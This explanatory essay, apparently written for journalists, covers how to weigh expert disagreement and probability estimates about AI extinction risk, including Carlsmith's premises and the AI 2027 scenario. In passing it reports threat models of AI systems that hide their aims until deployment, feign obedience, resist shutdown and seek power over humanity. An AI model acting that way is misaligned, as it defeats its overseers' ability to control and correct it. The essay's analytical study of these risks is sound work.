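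On this test, the AI debate has no clear winner. People who warn about AI have answered the objection that machines lack a drive to dominate, and critics have replied to that answer. The critics have done better on the question of how a hostile system would kill everyone. Vermeer's team at RAND worked through specific weapons, while Hinton gave a list on television. Yudkowsky and Soares narrate one scenario at length in their book, but it doesn't address the obstacles that Vermeer's team found.

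Goldman's point about numbers is the one that coverage of AI most often misses. Suppose an expert, X, believes a claim. How far that should move an outsider depends on a ratio:

P(X believes the claim, if it is true) ÷ P(X believes the claim, if it is false)

When a second expert, Y, agrees, the outsider multiplies that ratio by another:

P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

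If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". This applies even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether or not X is right.

In an invented example, an outsider starts at even odds on a claim, and X would accept the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false.

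| Second expert who agrees | Combined ratio | Outsider's credence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 80% |
| Equally reliable and fully independent | 16 | 94% |
| Follows X 90% of the time when X is right, 60% when X is wrong | 6 | 86% |
| Follows X 90% of the time either way | 4 | 80% |

A hundred experts like the one in the last row would still leave the outsider at 80%. This matters for the warnings of September 2026, because Coxon reported what colleagues at two companies believed and Hubinger is one of those colleagues. Their posts are therefore not two independent findings. Sceptics who take their view from one well-known critic are not independent either. Agreement is stronger evidence if people reached it separately, or if they looked for faults in someone else's reasons and found none.

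Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. He thinks the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. There is some room for doubt about the principle, because choosing whom to follow can itself take judgement. If many able people defer to X, an outsider may learn something about X, though each follower is still not an independent source of evidence for X's view.

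Credentials don't help readers choose between the famous researchers, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award and disagree about AI risk. The award was also for work on neural networks, which is only part of what the argument is about.

Goldman thinks interests matter mainly when one expert has a reason to distort the truth and the rival has none. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. In AI, both sides have interests, so the comparison doesn't favour either. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole research community, such as overstating results to win funding, because an outsider can't detect it by comparing members. Researchers who build AI need funders to believe in its promise, and researchers who study its dangers need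 them to believe in the dangers. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks whether outsiders are helpless when all the experts may have such interests, which he suspects is usually the case.

Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence of all. In 2000 an ordinary person could not know whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Someone who often gets such predictions right earns trust from people who can't follow the calculations. This method works badly for predictions of extinction. If one came true, nobody would be left to credit the forecaster, and a decade without extinction would not discredit a forecast of 10%. Outsiders can, however, check the same people's nearer-term predictions, such as how soon AI would manage a given task or how quickly organisations would hand important work to it. A good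 record on the speed of AI progress is a reason to trust someone's other predictions about speed, but a weaker reason to trust their claims about what a superintelligence would do.

### Disagreement between equals

Goldman's outsider knows less than either expert. Other philosophers ask what the experts themselves should do when they disagree. They call two people epistemic peers on a question if both have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. In the standard example, from David Christensen in 2007, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their answers, since they are equally likely to have made a mistake. Adam Elga defended a more general version the same year, called the equal weight view. It holds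 that a person should set aside the reasoning in dispute and consider a peer as likely to be right as they are.

Thomas Kelly had argued against this in 2005. Kelly held that if two people have the same evidence and one has reasoned from it correctly, that person need not revise their view just because the other has made a mistake. Kelly later accepted that a peer's opinion is some evidence, but maintained that the original evidence still counts and may outweigh it.

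Hinton has done roughly what Elga and Christensen recommend. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Hinton's independent assessment puts the odds of AI killing everyone above 50%. He explained in 2024 that he gives a lower number in public because other people he knows think the risk is smaller. Since his public figure already includes his colleagues' opinions, reporters can't treat it as independent confirmation of them.

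The equal weight view suggests that an outside commentator should start somewhere in the middle, but the middle depends on the type of average used. The Forecasting Research Institute's concerned and sceptical groups gave estimates of 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary average of these is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which treats every tenfold difference alike, is about 1.5%. The view is more useful for setting tone, since it implies that a commentator shouldn't present either camp's conclusion as obvious while equally informed people reject it.

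Kelly's position implies that a commentator should examine the reasons each side gives. If one side has made an identifiable mistake, the story should point it out, however many distinguished people have made it. This is good advice for a reporter who has a month and a technical adviser, but it is less useful on an afternoon's deadline.

Elga also observed that people in messy disputes seldom treat their opponents as peers, which fits disputes about AI well. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, and each sees the other's answers to those questions as a reason to doubt the other's judgement. Both can then keep their views without breaking the equal weight rule.

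### Why AI experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, after emailing 1,090 people, and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Experts in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Those in the first cluster also tended to want advanced AI sooner.

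About 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, and a headline that reported only one figure would misrepresent their views.

Field's best-known result concerns "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on. Only 21% of the experts knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low.) Experts who knew the safety literature better tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

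Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. The data are consistent with this but are not strong evidence for it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could just as easily run the other way, with worried people reading more of the literature. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, and this small, distinctive group could account for part of the correlation. Half the sample (51%) expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, so many people evidently held a version of the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

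Field also ran an experiment that counts against the unfamiliarity explanation. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. But a short passage is a weak test of whether familiarity changes opinions, and only 87 people got past that stage.

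In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two subject experts) and eleven concerned experts spend eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing by text and video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap therefore narrowed by about five percentage points, nearly all of it on the concerned side, but the debate explains only part of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started taking notice after the release of GPT-4.

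Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case doesn't explain the remaining disagreement. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain most of it either. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their views about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, roughly one percentage point.

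The sceptics and the concerned group differed more about the long run and about what counts as a good reason. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps are much use for forecasting. The concerned group started from what humans did to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether killing every human would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts were much closer when they covered the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

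The study can't show how experts in general divide, because the organisers picked people for their disagreement, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped to find the concerned participants. But it does make implausible the common view that one side would change its mind if it did the reading. A reporter should therefore be slow to describe sceptics as uninformed or worriers as confused, at least when they belong to the minority on each side who have studied the other's case.

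### When dissent deserves a hearing

Some minority views do lose their claim to attention. In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) tried to say when. They think dissent usually helps science, even when it is wrong, but that some of it does harm by forcing scientists to answer the same bad objections endlessly and by making them afraid to defend unwelcome conclusions. They propose that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful if it meets four conditions together:

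1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The research avoids risks to producers at the public's expense.
4. Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Their clearest example is bisphenol A, a chemical that acts like oestrogen. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found an association with harm, and no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that hardly responds to oestrogen. Every experiment has to balance the risk of false alarms against the risk of missing something, but these studies broke toxicologists' agreed rule that test animals must be sensitive to the substance being tested.

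Neither side of the AI debate meets all the conditions for condemning dissent. The severe warnings fail the third, because acting on them would impose costs on producers for the sake of the public. Dismissals by AI companies and their suppliers come closer, since a mistaken dismissal could be disastrous and the public would bear most of the damage. But there is no established finding of danger for them to dissent from, and no agreed standard of evidence about systems that nobody has built. Because the account focuses on producers' risks, it also always makes dissent that suits an industry easier to condemn than dissent that hurts one.

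Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann criticize the account in their 2018 book *The Fight against Doubt*. They point out that it misses two clear cases of harmful dissent, because people who deny that HIV causes AIDS or that childhood vaccines are safe are working against the interests of drug companies. They also argue that scientists often disagree about whether someone has broken a standard, because one group discards as noise what another regards as signal. The missed cases make the account much less useful, but as Miller notes in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, they don't strictly refute it, because it only claims to give sufficient conditions.

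They object more generally that any filter strong enough to remove bad dissent will also remove good science. Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014), in *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, had already rejected two popular filters, one requiring dissenters to respond to criticism of their views and the other requiring them to share some standards with the mainstream. They think public trust matters more than policing dissent, because fringe claims do limited damage where people trust mainstream scientists. *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* calls targeting dissent "both misguided and dangerous". Leuschner, in *Is it appropriate to ‘target’ inappropriate dissent?*, replies that someone still has to expose dissent that interested parties have manufactured. The two positions conflict less for a journalist than for a science funder, since a journalist can report who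 paid for a study without trying to silence its author.

Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, tries to repair the four conditions by scoring each by degree and judging them together, which would let them cover the HIV and vaccine cases again. Miller replaces them with questions about fairness, political legitimacy and whether the research could have found an unwelcome result. In Miller's example, an industry researcher found that genetically modified corn had killed nearly all the ladybirds that ate it by the eighth day. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. It is worth checking whether AI safety tests have also been designed to avoid an unwelcome result, whichever conclusion the tester prefers.

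Miller also gives three signs that a consensus reflects knowledge: the experts mean the same things by the same words, their evidence comes from several different methods, and they are socially diverse. The first sign is missing among AI researchers, who use "catastrophe" and "human-level AI" in several senses. There is therefore no well-founded consensus on extinction risk that would entitle a commentator to dismiss either view as mere dissent.

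### Three shortcuts

Many commentators skip all of this and rely on a quick argument about the people involved.

People who make minority arguments about AI risk sometimes profit from fear, and a reporter should say so, but a financial motive is a poor reason to dismiss an argument. Biddle and Leuschner had good reason to use motive against climate sceptics but decided against it. It is very hard to prove that someone acts only for money, some dissenters are sincere, and scientists who want fame or reward can still do good work, partly because competition leads them to pursue different lines of research. Furman, in a review of *The Fight against Doubt* that shares the book's title, notes that Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety, had investments in the vaccine industry, and that Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the UN's climate panel, had investments in alternative energy.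 A rule that excluded people with a financial stake would have excluded both men.

Motive matters most when a claim rests on the speaker's word. Coxon's account of what colleagues privately believe is testimony, so it is fair to ask whether he stood to gain from it. But anyone can examine the premises of the argument that a misaligned system would resist correction, and the argument would be equally strong if a chip company had paid for it. People were also making versions of it long before AI companies had valuations to protect.

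The failure of past predictions of human extinction is a weak reason to dismiss a new warning. Every such prediction with a date in the past has failed, but survivors would see the same record whether past dangers had been small or large, because nobody would be left to look back on a prediction that came true. A warning that gives a probability can also be accurate even if the disaster never happens. If five independent warnings each correctly gave a 10% chance of disaster, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five disasters happened.

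The record of past doom predictions matters because it shows that people make them easily and often, so the existence of a warning is weak evidence of danger. Someone whose nearer-term predictions failed has also lost credibility. But this is a reason to ask for the argument behind the warning and read it. Warnings of smaller catastrophes, which leave survivors who can compare the warning with the outcome, have a more mixed record.

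**"Disagreement itself shows the field is immature."** This argument supports those who warn about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares write that roughly all the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have agreed that thermonuclear war risked a global catastrophe, whereas the three Turing Award winners are split two to one. They say a mature field doesn't normally have such disagreement about how a machine works. Immaturity is usually reassuring, they add, because physicists still arguing about the nature of matter could not build a bomb. They think AI is different because companies can grow ever more powerful systems without understanding them.

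If Anyone Builds It concedes that disagreement among experts "doesn't establish the book's thesis", but it establishes less than the book suggests. Much of the dispute is about social questions, such as how quickly people will delegate to AI and how well society will respond, rather than how AI works. Experts in mature fields disagree about social forecasts all the time. Three prizewinners are also a tiny sample. If the field is immature, that undermines confident warnings as well as confident reassurance. The book is more convincing when it concludes that a lack of consensus is no evidence that things are fine, and when it tells readers to evaluate the arguments.

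### Tests a commentator can use

None of these tests requires the ability to train a model.

- **Write out the premises.** The argument about loss of control survives this, and it becomes clear which steps experts doubt. "AI will kill us all by 2030" has no premises until someone supplies them.
- **Find support that doesn't depend on the speaker's word.** An experiment or incident that outsiders have examined counts for more than an insider's impression, though it may support only one step.
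- **Put the best objection to the people making the claim.** For extinction, that is the question of how a hostile system would get past the practical obstacles to killing everyone. A vague reply is worth reporting as a weakness.
- **Count routes, not names.** Ask how the supporters came to their view, and whether any of them changed their mind after looking for faults in it.
- **Ask what would change their minds, and by when.** An answer that depends on events before 2030 is much more useful than one that depends on the catastrophe.
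- **Ask the people who dismiss the claim the same questions.** "What would you expect to see first if you were wrong?" is as fair to LeCun as it is to Hubinger.

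## How does an argument differ from a forecast?

An argument alone gives no probability. To turn it into a forecast, a person has to decide how much to trust each of its premises. People who have studied the same argument about AI assign probabilities that differ more than a hundredfold.

### Strong steps, doubtful conclusion

Philosophers call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Suppose someone argues that any system much smarter than its makers will escape their control, that some company will build such a system, and that some system will therefore escape its makers' control. This argument is valid, and a listener can see that while rejecting both premises.

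Short versions of the argument for AI risk easily become invalid when "could" in the premises turns into "will" in the conclusion. If AI could become smarter than people, and something smarter than people could destroy them, it follows at most that AI could destroy people.

Most premises about the future are uncertain, so a person holds each with some credence. To get a credence in the whole chain, they multiply their credence in the first premise by their credence in the second given the first, then by their credence in the third given the first two, and so on. The product falls quickly over six premises.

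| Credence in each premise, assuming the earlier ones | Credence that all six are true |
|---|---|
| 99% | 94% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 50% | 1.6% |

If someone gives each step of a six-step argument a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only about 53%. At 89% per step, it falls just below 50%. An expert can therefore call the argument strong and the catastrophe unlikely without contradicting themselves. An expert who says "I can't find a bad step in it" is assessing the argument, so a reporter who wants a forecast has to ask for one.

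### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith applied this multiplication to the case for AI catastrophe. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on such risks. His argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best people at some tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion.

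Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to ask 21 superforecasters about the same premises. Their final medians date from May 2023. Each percentage is the probability of a premise if all the premises above it are true, and "product so far" is the product of the percentages down to that row.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
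|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
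| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith explained each figure. He gave the third premise only 40% because he expected ordinary testing to catch many dangerous systems. A system that hides its aims until someone deploys it would need a particular set of incentives, and developers would be watching for it. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less serious than the end of human control. Early disasters might also prompt recalls, laws and treaties. But he doubted that countries would coordinate well, and he expected careless developers to put pressure on careful ones.

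Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". His lowest and highest plausible figures for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises, so it doesn't show which step he had come to find more likely. A story that cites "Carlsmith's 5%" as his current view is using a number he gave up more than four years ago.

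Open Philanthropy also published twelve reviews of the work, with the reviewers' own probabilities. Half put the overall risk at 2% or less, and half at 3.5% or more. The estimates ranged from 0.00002%, or one in five million, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to above 77%, from Nate Soares. The foundation chose the reviewers, so their estimates don't represent any wider group. But they had all read the same careful argument, so the spread can't come from some of them having heard only a slogan.

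Small disagreements about premises add up to a large disagreement about the conclusion. One reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave the same figures as Carlsmith for the second, third and fourth premises, but 25% instead of 65% for the first, 20% instead of 40% for the fifth and 50% instead of 95% for the last. His overall probability was 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's.

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith in each of the first three premises and much less confident in the last three. They thought it more likely than he did that dangerous systems would be easier to build than safe ones, but they also thought people would probably contain the damage. Summarising this as doubt about the whole argument would miss the difference. Their low figure for the last premise is also partly a moral judgement, which better evidence about AI would not settle. Someone who expects AI systems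 to create a good future may not regard the end of human control as a catastrophe.

### Does a long chain bias the answer?

The main objection to this method is that anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith lists three ways it might happen.

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can understate the probability of its conclusion. When people estimate each premise, they may not fully assume that the earlier ones are true. If six premises each have a 50% chance of being true, but are either all true or all false, the chance that all six are true is 50%, while multiplying their separate probabilities gives 1.6%. People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total whether or not it adds real doubt. Finally, the conclusion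 may be true even if a premise is false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive.

Soares makes the objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where he accepts that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number "much too low". He would rather reverse the argument and treat survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. For example, if people must succeed at six things and have a 90% chance at each, they have a 47% chance of failing at least one.

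Carlsmith accepts the third point. He treats his product as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI that don't fit all six premises. To test for the other two biases, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also wrote versions in which the premises describe things going well. He admits this is a weak test, since he already had the six figures in mind. His better reply is that a short argument can also mislead, by hiding how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do depend on many conditions.

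The reviewers' answers suggest that the bias is real for some people, though they don't show how large it is. Daniel Kokotajlo's figures for the six premises multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median estimate that all six premises are true was 1%. Some of that gap is a statistical artefact, because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. Even 1% is far below Carlsmith's estimate. A reporter interviewing someone who has split a forecast into premises like this can ask for both the product and the direct estimate, and ask why they differ.

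### When the argument itself may be wrong

Carlsmith's method deals with doubts about premises one at a time. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with the possibility that an argument has a flaw that nobody has noticed. An expert's calculation, they point out, gives the probability of an event on the assumption that the calculation is right. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, in the broad sense that its theory, model and arithmetic are good enough for the purpose. Then:

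P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "assuming". The first half of the formula covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second half covers the case where it isn't.

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and that, if it is, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The reader should then put the chance of disaster at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

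Ord and his colleagues tested the idea on fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the planet into more of itself. In 1999 physicists argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying stars, and put the risk below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

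The safety case turned out to have a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, for the same reason that the failure of past doom predictions is weak evidence. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier estimate. The assurance had until then been less solid than its authors believed, though the mistake had not hidden a danger.

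Having several independent arguments reduces this kind of doubt. When the much larger collider at CERN raised fears about black holes, physicists argued first that any such black hole would evaporate. They then argued that one that didn't evaporate could not shed its electric charge in the way a disaster would require. Finally, they used the survival of very dense stars to rule out black holes that would grow fast enough to be dangerous. All three arguments would have to fail for the danger to be real. Ord and colleagues found this far more convincing than a single chain of reasoning, though they still wanted a further review.

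Doubt about an argument raises a very low probability that rests on it, and for the same reason lowers a very high one. The second effect matters more for severe warnings about AI. In an invented example, a researcher is impressed by an argument for AI catastrophe and thinks the chance of catastrophe is 90% if the argument is sound. But theoretical arguments about systems nobody has built often go wrong, so the researcher gives this one only a 20% chance of being sound, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% if it isn't.

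(0.90 × 0.20) + (0.01 × 0.80) = 0.18 + 0.008 = 0.188, or about 19%

A careless interviewer could make this person look like an alarmist by quoting only the 90%, or like a sceptic by quoting only the 20%. Only the 19% is their forecast. It is nearly twice the 10% that made headlines in September 2026, even though this person thinks the argument is probably wrong.

The result depends heavily on the credence in the argument. At 5% instead of 20%, the total drops to 5.5%, and at 1% it drops to 1.9%. The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails matters as well. If the researcher thinks that AI might cause a catastrophe in some other way, and puts that chance at 10% instead of 1%, the total rises to 26%. A critic who refutes one argument for danger has removed a reason for worry, but has not shown that the danger is zero. (Whether anyone can estimate these inputs well is a separate question.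 The formula only keeps a person's opinions consistent with one another.)

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a conditional claim. In full, their thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. Their reasons form a chain:

1. Because training shapes an AI system's goals, what it comes to want will match its developers' intentions only loosely, and the mismatch will grow as it gains abilities and options that it lacked in training.
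2. Hardly any of the goals it might end up with are best served by keeping people alive and well.
3. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, possibly by means that people can't foresee.
4. Developers could not learn from the failure and try again, because nobody would survive it.

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Carlsmith's original figures allow a rough comparison. If his first two premises are true, so that powerful planning systems are feasible and the incentives to build them are strong, his probabilities for the other four multiply to about a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. Some of the difference arises because his systems need not be as capable as a superintelligence, but most of it is a real dispute about how hard it is to give AI the right goals and how well people would respond to early failures.

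The thesis includes no date and no probability that anyone will build such a system, so anyone who wants a forecast has to supply both. A reader who gives the conditional claim 95% and thinks there is a 20% chance that someone builds superintelligence in this way by 2040 gets a 19% chance of extinction by this route. Another reader may also give the claim 95% but expect governments to stop the work, or present methods to fall short of superintelligence, and so get a figure near zero. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt, which would be pointless if they thought extinction was inevitable.

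A conditional claim is also harder to refute than a forecast. If nobody has built a superintelligence by 2040, the thesis will still be untested. Only a superintelligence that was built by roughly today's methods and left people alive would refute it outright. Until then, critics have to attack the premises, and Yudkowsky and Soares can't fairly count every year of AI progress as confirmation, since faster progress affects whether superintelligence gets built but is little evidence that it would kill everyone.

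El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, presents the book's conditional argument as a forecast. He reports that the book and the scenario "AI 2027" both assert that superintelligence "will almost certainly destroy or render humanity obsolete within the next decade", but the book sets no such deadline. A later comparison table is closer to the book's argument, saying that any superhuman AI will inevitably kill humanity. His own objections are useful because they address the premises. As of November 2025, he wrote, nobody had observed an AI that kept improving itself without human direction, had its own strategic awareness, or had a dangerous misalignment that developers could not fix. These observations counted against a forecast of imminent catastrophe, but they have less force against a claim about a kind of system that did not yet exist.

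### "AI 2027" as a story and as a forecast

A scenario is a detailed account of one way events might unfold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published a scenario called "AI 2027" in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. During 2027, its systems overtake the best human programmers, then the best AI researchers, and then people at everything. One of them, Agent-4, appears obedient while working against its makers. The story has two endings. In one, the company races on and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

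"AI 2027" has two endings, so it does not predict extinction. No scenario this detailed is likely to come true in full. Detail makes a story more vivid and easier to check, but also less probable. If a story contains 20 events, each with a 95% chance given the ones before it, there is only a 36% chance that all of them happen.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was not the team's median forecast. While they were writing, Kokotajlo's median for the start of very rapid, AI-driven progress moved from 2027 to 2028, but they kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, explained this on publication in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* and suggested reading the story as a faster-than-expected case. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance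 that by 2027 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts his median at 2034.

The authors have since moved their dates both earlier and later. Their updates use different milestones, so the rows below don't form a single series.

| Update | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI fully automates coding | Kokotajlo's median late 2029, Eli Lifland's early 2032 |
| First quarter of 2026 | AI fully automates coding | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028, Lifland's mid-2030 |
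| Second quarter of 2026 | Several milestones | Slightly earlier than before |
| November 2026 | AI can take over AI research | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, on the same assumption |

The forecast dates first moved later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In February 2026 the authors checked their story against events and found that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they had described, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

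The press treated the first revision as a delay to doomsday. In January the Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, although the article noted that the new forecast gave no date for that destruction. Kokotajlo wrote on X that the team had expected later dates than 2027 even when it published the scenario, and that its timelines were now "a bit longer still". The group also posted a clarification that it had never been confident of 2027, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*.

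Then the dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward by more than a year, and its delayed second-quarter update moved the dates slightly earlier still. The largest shift came in November, after a report by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers who had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

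In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lifland and Kokotajlo's response. Lifland moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo wrote that the rapid phase would "unfortunately" come in 2027 after all. They estimated that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in their story. Mowshowitz shares many of their worries, but he puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people now treat a real possibility as the default expectation.

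The weight that the November revision deserves depends on evidence that outsiders can't fully see. Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's report, calling it proprietary, and one sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in everyday work than it does on benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than in "AI 2027". Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, and METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they studied. Either way, El Louadi's year-old picture of progress that depends entirely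 on human effort now looks out of date, though nobody has yet observed the predicted runaway process.

The November forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. A writer who omits that condition changes the claim, as with the scenario-based medians from the LEAP panel. The word "control" needs care too. Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to twelve months. An OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz complained that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

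All of these revisions concern when AI will reach some level of ability, which corresponds to Carlsmith's first premise. If that premise goes from 65% to 100% and nothing else changes, the product of his original probabilities rises only from 5% to 8%, and the superforecasters' from 0.2% to 0.3%. An early arrival might also make the later premises more likely, because developers would have less time to solve misalignment and governments less time to react. That is a separate claim, though, and it needs evidence beyond the earlier date.

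## Should probabilities of doom be quoted, and in what form?

The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research by the end of 2027, and people will be able to check that forecast then. No one would be alive to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction. Critics conclude that probabilities of doom are guesses that look like measurements, and that governments should ignore them. Defenders reply that people who refuse to give a number still act on an unstated guess. Both have a point, and a writer can reasonably quote such a number if somebody actually claims it and the writer gives enough detail that nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

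### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor hold the "normal technology" view, and their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the fullest case against using extinction probabilities in public policy. They argue that most percentages people see come from a tested method, so people assume a method even where there is none. They reissued the essay in autumn 2026 and wrote that the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They don't oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

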